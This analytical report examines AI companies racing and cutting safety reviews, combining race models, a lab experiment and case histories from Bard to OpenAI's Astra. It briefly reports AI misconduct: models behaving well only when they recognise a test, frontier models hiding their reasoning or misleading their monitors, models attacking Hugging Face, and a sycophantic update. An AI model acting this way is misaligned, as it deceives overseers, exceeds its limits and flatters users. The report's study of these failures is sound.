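The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to Gan's calculation. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how much a common rule would achieve if competition were that strong, but it is not evidence that competition is that strong. If the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model leads companies to spend half their computing power this way.

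The comparisons between policies are more informative. In Gan's model, if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent. If one company adopted the slower pace alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. The Chicago paper gives a little more reason for hope about a company acting alone, because it finds that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. Neither model supports the simplest version of Anthropic's worry, in which rivals carry on as before, but Gan's supports Anthropic's conclusion that a common rule achieves far more than one company acting alone.

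Gan's calibration shows a limit that all these models share. They can show how incentives combine, for example that a company can rationally hurry even when it fears that doing so could cause a catastrophe, but not how heavily a real chief executive weighs a rival's launch date against an unfinished test. To measure that, an economist would need to observe many launches in which the rival's date moved and see whether the review got shorter.

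### When restraint survives

Real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

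A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Suppose α − β is 10 per cent a year and the pace of safety, g, is half the racing pace. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both keep exactly to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year and they face no risk. With a constant yearly rate of disaster λ, racing is better for the pair only if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 per cent in this example.

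Two firms may not reach the outcome that is best for them jointly, because each decides for itself. If they are level and one is sure to race, the other would lose ground by pausing and would not reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when risk is low, while at high risk mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. Restraint works because a firm that breaks away gains only a temporary lead, as its rival then races until it catches up. At intermediate risk the firms may race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other, so a believable promise could change the outcome.

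Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about the AGI race and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. The risk appears in every player's payoff whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. If a rival is going to release a dangerous system tomorrow, a player faces much the same risk by releasing one today as by waiting, whether the probability of disaster is 10 or 50 per cent. The two models differ on whether one player's restraint can change what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, so a greater danger gives both firms more reason to hold back.

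For that to work, a firm has to notice in time what its rival is doing. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can stop only once and for good. If carrying on would raise a firm's profits by 8 per cent a year but brings a 10 per cent yearly rate of disaster, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately what the other does, both stop by the time the rate of disaster overtakes the growth in profits. If each learns too slowly what the other has done, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

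At moderate levels of trust, faster detection may not help, because it can give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. This incentive disappears only when detection becomes even faster.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But their teams learn how capable their rivals are before making one final choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond. The difference matters for the inspectors Amodei wants inside AI companies. If an inspector confirms that a rival has stopped training, it is easier for a company to stop too, but if the inspector reveals only that the rival is two weeks behind, the leader may hurry. Secret internal AI models are also a problem because, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a firm can hide its progress,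 the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

Liability can also restore caution. Tan finds that waiting becomes worthwhile again once the liability that falls only on whoever deploys is large enough. Unlike the harm from a shared disaster, this liability does not cancel out in the choice between deploying and waiting.

For everyday harms, competition can increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers companies that build products on a single supplier's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. These mistakes cost an agency money through penalties or a damaged reputation. Its cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data and b/n^β is the part that more data can reduce. If β is one half, quadrupling the data halves that part.

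In Tsoy's model, a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Agencies therefore usually spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency but its fees recover only part of that value. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, and the result would not easily apply to them. A travel agency's customers notice bad advice within days and can go elsewhere, but a company gets no such regular feedback about a rare disaster.

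### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as the models predict. They paired participants, who each chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

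*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study that replayed the game with AI language models, gives the payoffs. Two safe players earned 1.0 each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2.0 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. A player therefore earned 1.4 more by choosing "Unsafe", whatever the other player did. But the player's own risk of a setback grew with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who chose "Unsafe" in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum faced a 30 per cent risk.

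The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds that a player would choose unsafely by about 80 per cent, enough to turn an even chance into roughly 65 per cent.

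The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose "Unsafe" more often than players who were ahead, but the main effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Because the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

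Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition added to risk-taking. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a bad AI release can harm the public. Still, the imitation is consistent with models in which firms respond to each other, and it suggests that companies could copy a shortcut they see a competitor take.

### What a short review costs

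Most of these models treat safety as a quantity that a company can choose directly. During a release review, much of that choice is how long to test. Suppose a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that t months of testing find the flaw, if there is one, with probability 1 − exp(−t/2), which means finding it takes two months on average. Suppose also that testing never raises a false alarm.

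One week is about 0.23 months, so a week of testing finds about 11 per cent of such flaws. If 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, a week of testing catches 11 of them and misses 89. Of the 989 models with a clean result, 9.0 per cent are flawed, barely below the 10 per cent before testing. Six months of testing finds 95 per cent of the flaws, and 0.55 per cent of the models with a clean result are then flawed.

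For an initial chance p and a detection rate k per month, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean result is p·exp(−kt) / (1 − p + p·exp(−kt)). The rate in the example is k = 1/2. Changing it changes the answer a great deal:

| Average time to find a flaw | After one week | After one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month (k = 2) | 6.6% | 1.5% | below 0.001% |
| Two months (k = 1/2) | 9.0% | 6.3% | 0.55% |
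| Six months (k = 1/6) | 9.7% | 8.6% | 3.9% |

Only the product of k and t matters, so a company that makes its testing four times faster can learn as much in one week as it used to learn in four. Faster testing does not help with flaws that the tests cannot detect. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, for example, k is close to zero however long the testing lasts.

The same example shows how competition and liability affect the length of a review. Suppose that each week of delay costs $10 million, that a flaw in a released model would cause $5 billion of harm, and that engineers can repair any flaw they find without further delay. The first week of testing has a 1.1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, so it prevents about $54 million of harm on average, well above the $10 million cost of the delay. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, the week would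 be worth only $5.4 million to it, and it would release the model without testing. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would test for about three and a half months. A rival's launch would shorten testing, because it raises the cost of each week of delay.

The smooth curve is also misleading about short reviews, because some flaws are harder to find than others and testers find the easy ones first. Suppose half the possible flaws take half a month to find on average and the other half take six months. After one month, the chance of a remaining flaw is 5.2 per cent, lower than the 6.3 per cent in the original example. After six months it is 2.0 per cent, almost four times the figure in the original example. A company that judged its testing by the first few weeks would therefore overestimate how much further testing would reduce the risk.

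A developer could get a better estimate from its own records of when people found each serious flaw, as long as it included flaws that users and outside researchers found after release. If it counted only the flaws its testers found before launch, a three-week review would appear to catch every one.

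## Cases in which review was shortened, overruled or skipped

Companies do not publish how long they planned to review a model or how long the review took. The public record of shortened reviews consists of about a dozen episodes, most of which came out through former staff, reporters or a lawsuit.

The evidence for these cases varies in strength. A company's admission is usually the strongest, because it goes against the company's interest. Internal documents come next, then named witnesses, especially those under oath. Anonymous witnesses are weaker, because only the reporter can judge whether they were in a position to know.

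### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft states in a policy paper that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In 2022, Microsoft nevertheless gave some Bing users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4, months before the model's public release and without the board's approval.

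Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described Microsoft's test in India to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that its Indian tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that they had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. The evidence for this bypass is the strongest on record because Microsoft has admitted the essential facts.

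The public still does not know who at Microsoft made the decision. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says OpenAI had advised against the test. The article summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The magazine also reported that OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test during a long briefing from Sam Altman, the chief executive. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it from an employee as she left the meeting.

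No public evidence connects the test to a rival's plans. The evidence of harm is also weak. Futurism reported that Indian users were complaining on a Microsoft forum about a badly behaved chatbot by late November 2022, more than two months before the product launched in the West. But when reporters asked about India in February 2023, Microsoft described a chat feature based on earlier models, so some of the complaints may concern a different system. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned.

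Competition is much easier to see in the Western launch of February 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of moving so quickly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Today (2023). Users soon received insults, lies and sulky replies from the chatbot, and Microsoft restricted its conversations. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through joint review, so this launch was approved, yet it caused more visible trouble than the unapproved test.

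### What OpenAI's board heard about approvals

Late in 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board, which then included Helen Toner, that a safety panel had approved features planned for GPT-4. *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, another summary of the New Yorker investigation, published by International Business Times, says Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most controversial features had not been approved. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that the panel had approved only one of three features. Both reports may depend on Toner, so they only weakly confirm each other.

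Neither report shows that OpenAI released the features without approval. They matter because a board that believes a review has taken place has no reason to step in. NASA's senior managers were in the same position when Marshall did not tell them about the O-ring waivers.

Toner first made the general accusation in a podcast in May 2024. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman "on multiple occasions" gave the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes. Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, cited an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had not dismissed Altman in November 2023 over product safety or the pace of development.

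WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary. The summary explains why the directors acted but does not establish whether the safety information they had received was accurate. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 blog post that graded her claims one at a time, concluded that her claim about that information could be serious but was not supported by details or documents. The reports about the GPT-4 features have since supplied some of the details, though the documents remain private.

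Her best-known example is weaker evidence of a bypass. Fortune (2024) quoted her saying of the November 2022 launch, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," and she repeated the claim in sworn testimony in May 2026, according to Daily Journal. Altman has not disputed it. But the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about eight months, and OpenAI regarded the launch as a low-key research preview. Staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Altman failed to tell the board about a launch that proved very important, but he may not have broken any procedure, since nobody has produced a rule that required him to tell them.

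Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a more specific account when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When lawyers asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". According to AI Directory's summary of her testimony, she had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she made sure the model went through the board anyway. The Wall Street Journal's 2025 account of the same dispute identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023.

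If Murati is right, this was an attempted reclassification that failed because one executive asked Kwon whether he had made the claim attributed to him. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by requiring him to put any such exemption in writing.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati, contending in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports. Molo asked an expert witness to assume this, though it conflicts with the account that Murati sent the model to the board. The witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

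Murati and Toner were both under oath, but neither is a neutral witness. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. Musk owns another competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he sued mainly to undermine it (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict does not show whether jurors believed Murati.

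### Google's fast track for Bard

Google's case has better evidence of competitive motive, because a company document directly links faster review to the response to a rival. ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's management in December 2022. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned a "green lane" to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

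Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. At the time, specialists in its Responsible Innovation group assessed new AI products against the company's published principles. The New York Times reported that April that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported that the group's director, Jen Gennai, had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Employees who tried it had complained that it gave bad advice about landing an aircraft and scuba diving.

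Gennai, who spoke to both outlets, said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra protections and disclaimers. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed.

By her account, the faster release was authorised. But anonymous sources told The New York Times that she had removed the reviewers' recommendation from the document and played down the dangers. If so, the senior leaders approved the launch without knowing that the specialists opposed it. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached the leaders could settle the dispute, but Google has published neither.

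The word "experiment" also limited what the reviewers could advise, although Google was offering Bard to the public in two countries. Bard later gave many wrong answers, as its rivals did, but there is no well-documented injury from the advice that worried the testers.

### Less time to test at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Staff had about a week for the safety tests, according to The Washington Post, and OpenAI had invited them to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. An unnamed member of the team that assessed catastrophic risks said the timetable had put the testers under pressure but they had finished the work. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

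OpenAI's rules required the tests but set no minimum time for them, so the launch complied with the rules if the team finished the tests. OpenAI's leaders had the authority to set the date. The timing suggests they wanted to get ahead of Google, and anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that this was the reason for the date.

Those sources also said that a second analysis, done after launch, found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. But OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium" in its system card, and its framework permitted release at that level. The sources and the company may have been applying different standards. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after launch.

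In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises the report. One source familiar with the testing of o3, then a forthcoming model, said that demand made the company want to release it faster, and called this reckless. Testers had been given up to six months with GPT-4, and another source said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

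A review lasting a few days would have ended before testers found those abilities, which is the best reason to take the shorter schedule seriously. Still, the comparison is not quite fair, because testers in 2022 were inventing many of their methods as they went, and by 2025 they could reuse them. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

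OpenAI could support this reply by publishing how many known flaws the automated tests catch and how many the slower methods catch. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the saved time came from efficiency.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, five days after the report and one day after it adopted the second version of its framework. METR wrote that it had tested the model before launch in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. This gives the anonymous accounts some support from a named organisation, although METR did not report that a particular danger was missed because of the short schedule.

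In 2026, testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to test models, which suggests that the practice has lasted. Money also limits testers, and a longer review would not help much if they could not afford the tests. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder test of hacking ability that would require models to exploit unpublished software flaws. The firm's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

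### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI has made the clearest company admission of a mistake, although it did not obviously shorten the review in question. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. In a detailed account a week later, OpenAI wrote that the update had passed its automated tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision the company called "the wrong call".

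OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers' warning was authorised and did not bypass its controls. The testers' doubts were vague, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could have measured the problem. Its trial measured whether people preferred the new version, and people often like a model that agrees with them. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the testers' doubts.

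The update did cause harm, at least of a diffuse kind. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, but nobody has counted the people affected. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when the numerical results looked good. Its account does not mention a competitor. Wanting to please users is a commercial motive, but a different one from rushing to launch before a rival.

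### Meta lets software make the first decision

In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked updates to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

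Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. NPR reported that Meta wanted to move faster as competition from companies such as TikTok and OpenAI grew.

This case is a rule change, and the reviews covered product features, so it is not evidence about how Meta tests its most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. Automated review may apply a clear rule more consistently than a tired employee. The questionnaire is the weak point, because a product team that doesn't recognise a danger will not describe it, and the system may then class the update as low-risk. Meta could check for this by having people review a random sample of the updates the system approved. The documents show what Meta planned,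 and there is no public example of a harm that the new system let through.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Between March and July 2025, three companies released important models without a system card. Outsiders can check the dates, but these show only when a company published its test results. A company might have run every test on time and written up the results late.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a report on the model. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 it was among the companies that promised to be open about how they apply their safety frameworks. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It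 published a short report on 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

An experimental label can be justified when a few people are using a model under supervision. Google gave this label to what was then its most capable model and within days offered the model free to the public. The risk depended on the number of users and the model's capabilities, which the label did not change.

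OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. Heidecke later argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, but o3 was not released until two days after GPT-4.1. A less capable model can also behave worse. Owain Evans, who researches how training can corrupt a model's behaviour, found that after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 in May.

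xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, which is unusual between rivals. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish any results until 20 August, six weeks after launch. The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, after xAI had changed its instructions. That was a real harm, but it came from a different model and is not evidence that xAI skipped tests on Grok 4.

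There is no direct evidence in any of the three cases that a rival's launch caused the delay. A company under competitive pressure may prefer to spend staff time on work other than writing a report, but it may also be that nobody had planned a report for launch day. In 2026 a watchdog group made a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards required by the company's own framework. OpenAI denied this.

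### What employees report about pressure

Some employees have described the pressure under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for very powerful AI, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she had watched the company move from research towards commercial products. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024. Both could see the company's priorities changing, but in these statements neither identified a release that went ahead without a required approval.

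*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the largest collection of recent testimony. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood what a release could mean feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer recognised how serious the risks were.

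These accounts are good evidence that worry is widespread, since so many people described it, although people who agree to speak to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how executives behave, because the sources were mostly predicting a decision the companies had not yet made. The two companies had in fact delayed some models that autumn.

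One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would avoid the review before a public release but would not remove the danger inside the company. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

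After Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei also promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Such a promise is easy to keep until a launch is at stake, but employees and investors can now remind him of it.

Competition for staff may give executives a reason to be more careful. The best researchers are scarce, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quotes an OpenAI investor who says chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such researchers. Researchers told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety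 practices, and several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there.

This freedom has limits. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, not of dissent. A company has to protect its secrets, but dismissals like these may discourage other employees from showing a reporter the documents that would substantiate an anonymous claim.

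### Strength of the evidence and known harm

The table gives the best public evidence for each episode. "Motive" means evidence that competition affected the review or the launch date, and "harm" means damage that people have connected to the release itself.

| Episode | Route | Best evidence | Motive | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Bypass | Company admission | None public | Complaints, perhaps about an older model |
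| Approvals for GPT-4 features, 2022 | Possible bypass | Named witness | None public | None known |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Attempted reclassification | Named witness under oath | None public | None known |
| Bard, 2023 | Sanctioned acceleration | Company official's account, disputed by anonymous witnesses | Internal document | Wrong answers, no documented injury |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Sanctioned acceleration | Anonymous witnesses, partly confirmed by the company | Timing and anonymous witnesses | Disputed |
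| o3, 2025 | Sanctioned acceleration | Anonymous witnesses, partly supported by METR | Anonymous witnesses | None known |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Authorised launch despite testers' doubts | Company admission | Wish to please users | Yes, but nobody has counted it |
| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Rule change | Internal documents | Press report | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Reclassification and late report | Company statement | None public | None known |
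| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Reclassification | Company statement | None public | None known |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Late report | Publication dates | None public | None known |

The flattering update caused the clearest harm, but OpenAI had carried out its usual tests and then misjudged the results. Where companies did shorten or avoid review, the known damage is small, partly because of luck and partly because the models of 2022 to 2025 could do less harm than current ones. Tracing an injury to a missing test is also hard. If a criminal got useful help from a model, investigators would need to know what the criminal asked and whether another week of testing would have exposed the weakness.

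### The cases that stay hidden

These episodes are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often companies cut review short or how often doing so leads to trouble. Suppose that companies shorten 100 reviews and 10 of the releases cause visible trouble. Reporters might hear about six of those 10 but only three of the other 90. Six of the nine cases in the news would then involve trouble, although the true rate was one in ten.

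Missing records can make companies look more careful than they are. A manager who skips an approval and leaves no record may be the only person who knows, and if the model causes no trouble, nobody has a reason to investigate. Such a bypass is therefore less likely to become public than an acceleration that a committee discussed and documented, because any member could talk about it later.

Disputes have exposed more of these cases than accidents have. OpenAI accounts for six of the eleven episodes in the table, and much of what is known about it came out through Musk's lawsuit and the board's attempt to dismiss Altman. Its staff may talk more than those of other companies, and Musk's lawyers could question its executives under oath, so the count does not show that OpenAI is the most reckless company. A company that behaved the same way but had loyal employees and no lawsuits would have a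 much cleaner public record.

Legal agreements have kept some people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised after the news site Vox revealed the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The public record from before then probably lacks accounts from some people who had something to report.

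Disclosure is also slow. Microsoft confirmed its test in India about a year and a half after it took place. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo took about as long to reach the press, and Murati did not testify about it publicly until two and a half years after the launch. At that pace, the first solid evidence of a bypass in late 2026 would appear in mid-2028, when the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

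## Cases in which a release was held back

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models they could have sold, while competing for the same customers and preparing to sell shares. The best documented case is Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI published accounts of the slowdown on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, so outsiders can compare what it did with a rule it had written sixteen months earlier.

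### How OpenAI slowed Astra

The slowdown began before OpenAI had any finding about Astra. Immediately after other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining tasks one by one before resuming them.

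OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. On 18 August it described the pause as a response to both the July breach and the evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it linked the pause only to the breach. The later account fits the dates better, because the pause seems to have ended by 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, so it must have started before that announcement.

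On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the conclusion the next day, along with stricter security controls and a pause limited to internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

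By 18 August, many Astra tasks had yet to be moved into more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The model went on sale within days as GPT-6 Astra.

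| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Research tasks that ran code or used internet tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Tasks that OpenAI had checked individually |
| 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run and many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
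| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs; wide access to the most advanced cyber features | Preparations for release |

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI's longest hold on a major run delayed those versions more than the model it was about to sell.

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many days the company lost, because it had not announced a launch date for Astra. Even on 1 September it declined to give one, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). About a month passed between the finding and the release, and ordinary review would have filled some of it. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the company later said the pause had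 hurt it competitively. A company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to stress what it gave up. The one figure OpenAI gave was an estimate that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development of a model designated Critical until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first but did not do so in time. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and approved the model's safeguards under the existing framework.

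It is harder to decide whether OpenAI kept the rule about halting. OpenAI appears to have accepted in early August that the rule applied. It wrote on 7 August that it was applying the same principle as in 2025, when it strengthened safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold in biology. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required the slowdown. This evidence weakens the possible defence that the rule did not apply until 1 September, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra was Critical, having previously only failed to rule this out.

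From then on, the rule required a halt, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work. There was a good reason not to stop everything, since a complete halt would also have stopped the training and tests that engineers needed to make Astra safer. A better rule would have exempted safety work and stopped everything else, but version 2 has no such exemption, and OpenAI's accounts do not show that only safety work continued.

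OpenAI's best defence is that the rule left open where, and in how much detail, the company had to specify the Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and other controls. If that list was the specification, the halt could end on the day it began. But the list contains much less about preventing misuse by customers, and OpenAI did not describe those safeguards in any detail until 1 September, four days after the large training run resumed.

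Even the September account is closer to a set of aims than to a standard. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not specify how robust or quick the safeguards had to be. It published these aims in the same post as its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so nobody outside the company could have used them to predict whether the model would pass.

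This case is more naturally described as an informal rule change than as an exception, a bypass or compliance. In practice, OpenAI replaced "stop until we have written the standard" with "continue the work that meets our new controls", without first amending the framework. An exception is the least likely explanation, because OpenAI did not announce one and none of the three accounts mentions the marginal-risk clause. Nothing published shows that anyone bypassed a required approval. The record fits compliance only if "halt" can mean a partial halt and a blog post can supply the missing standard.

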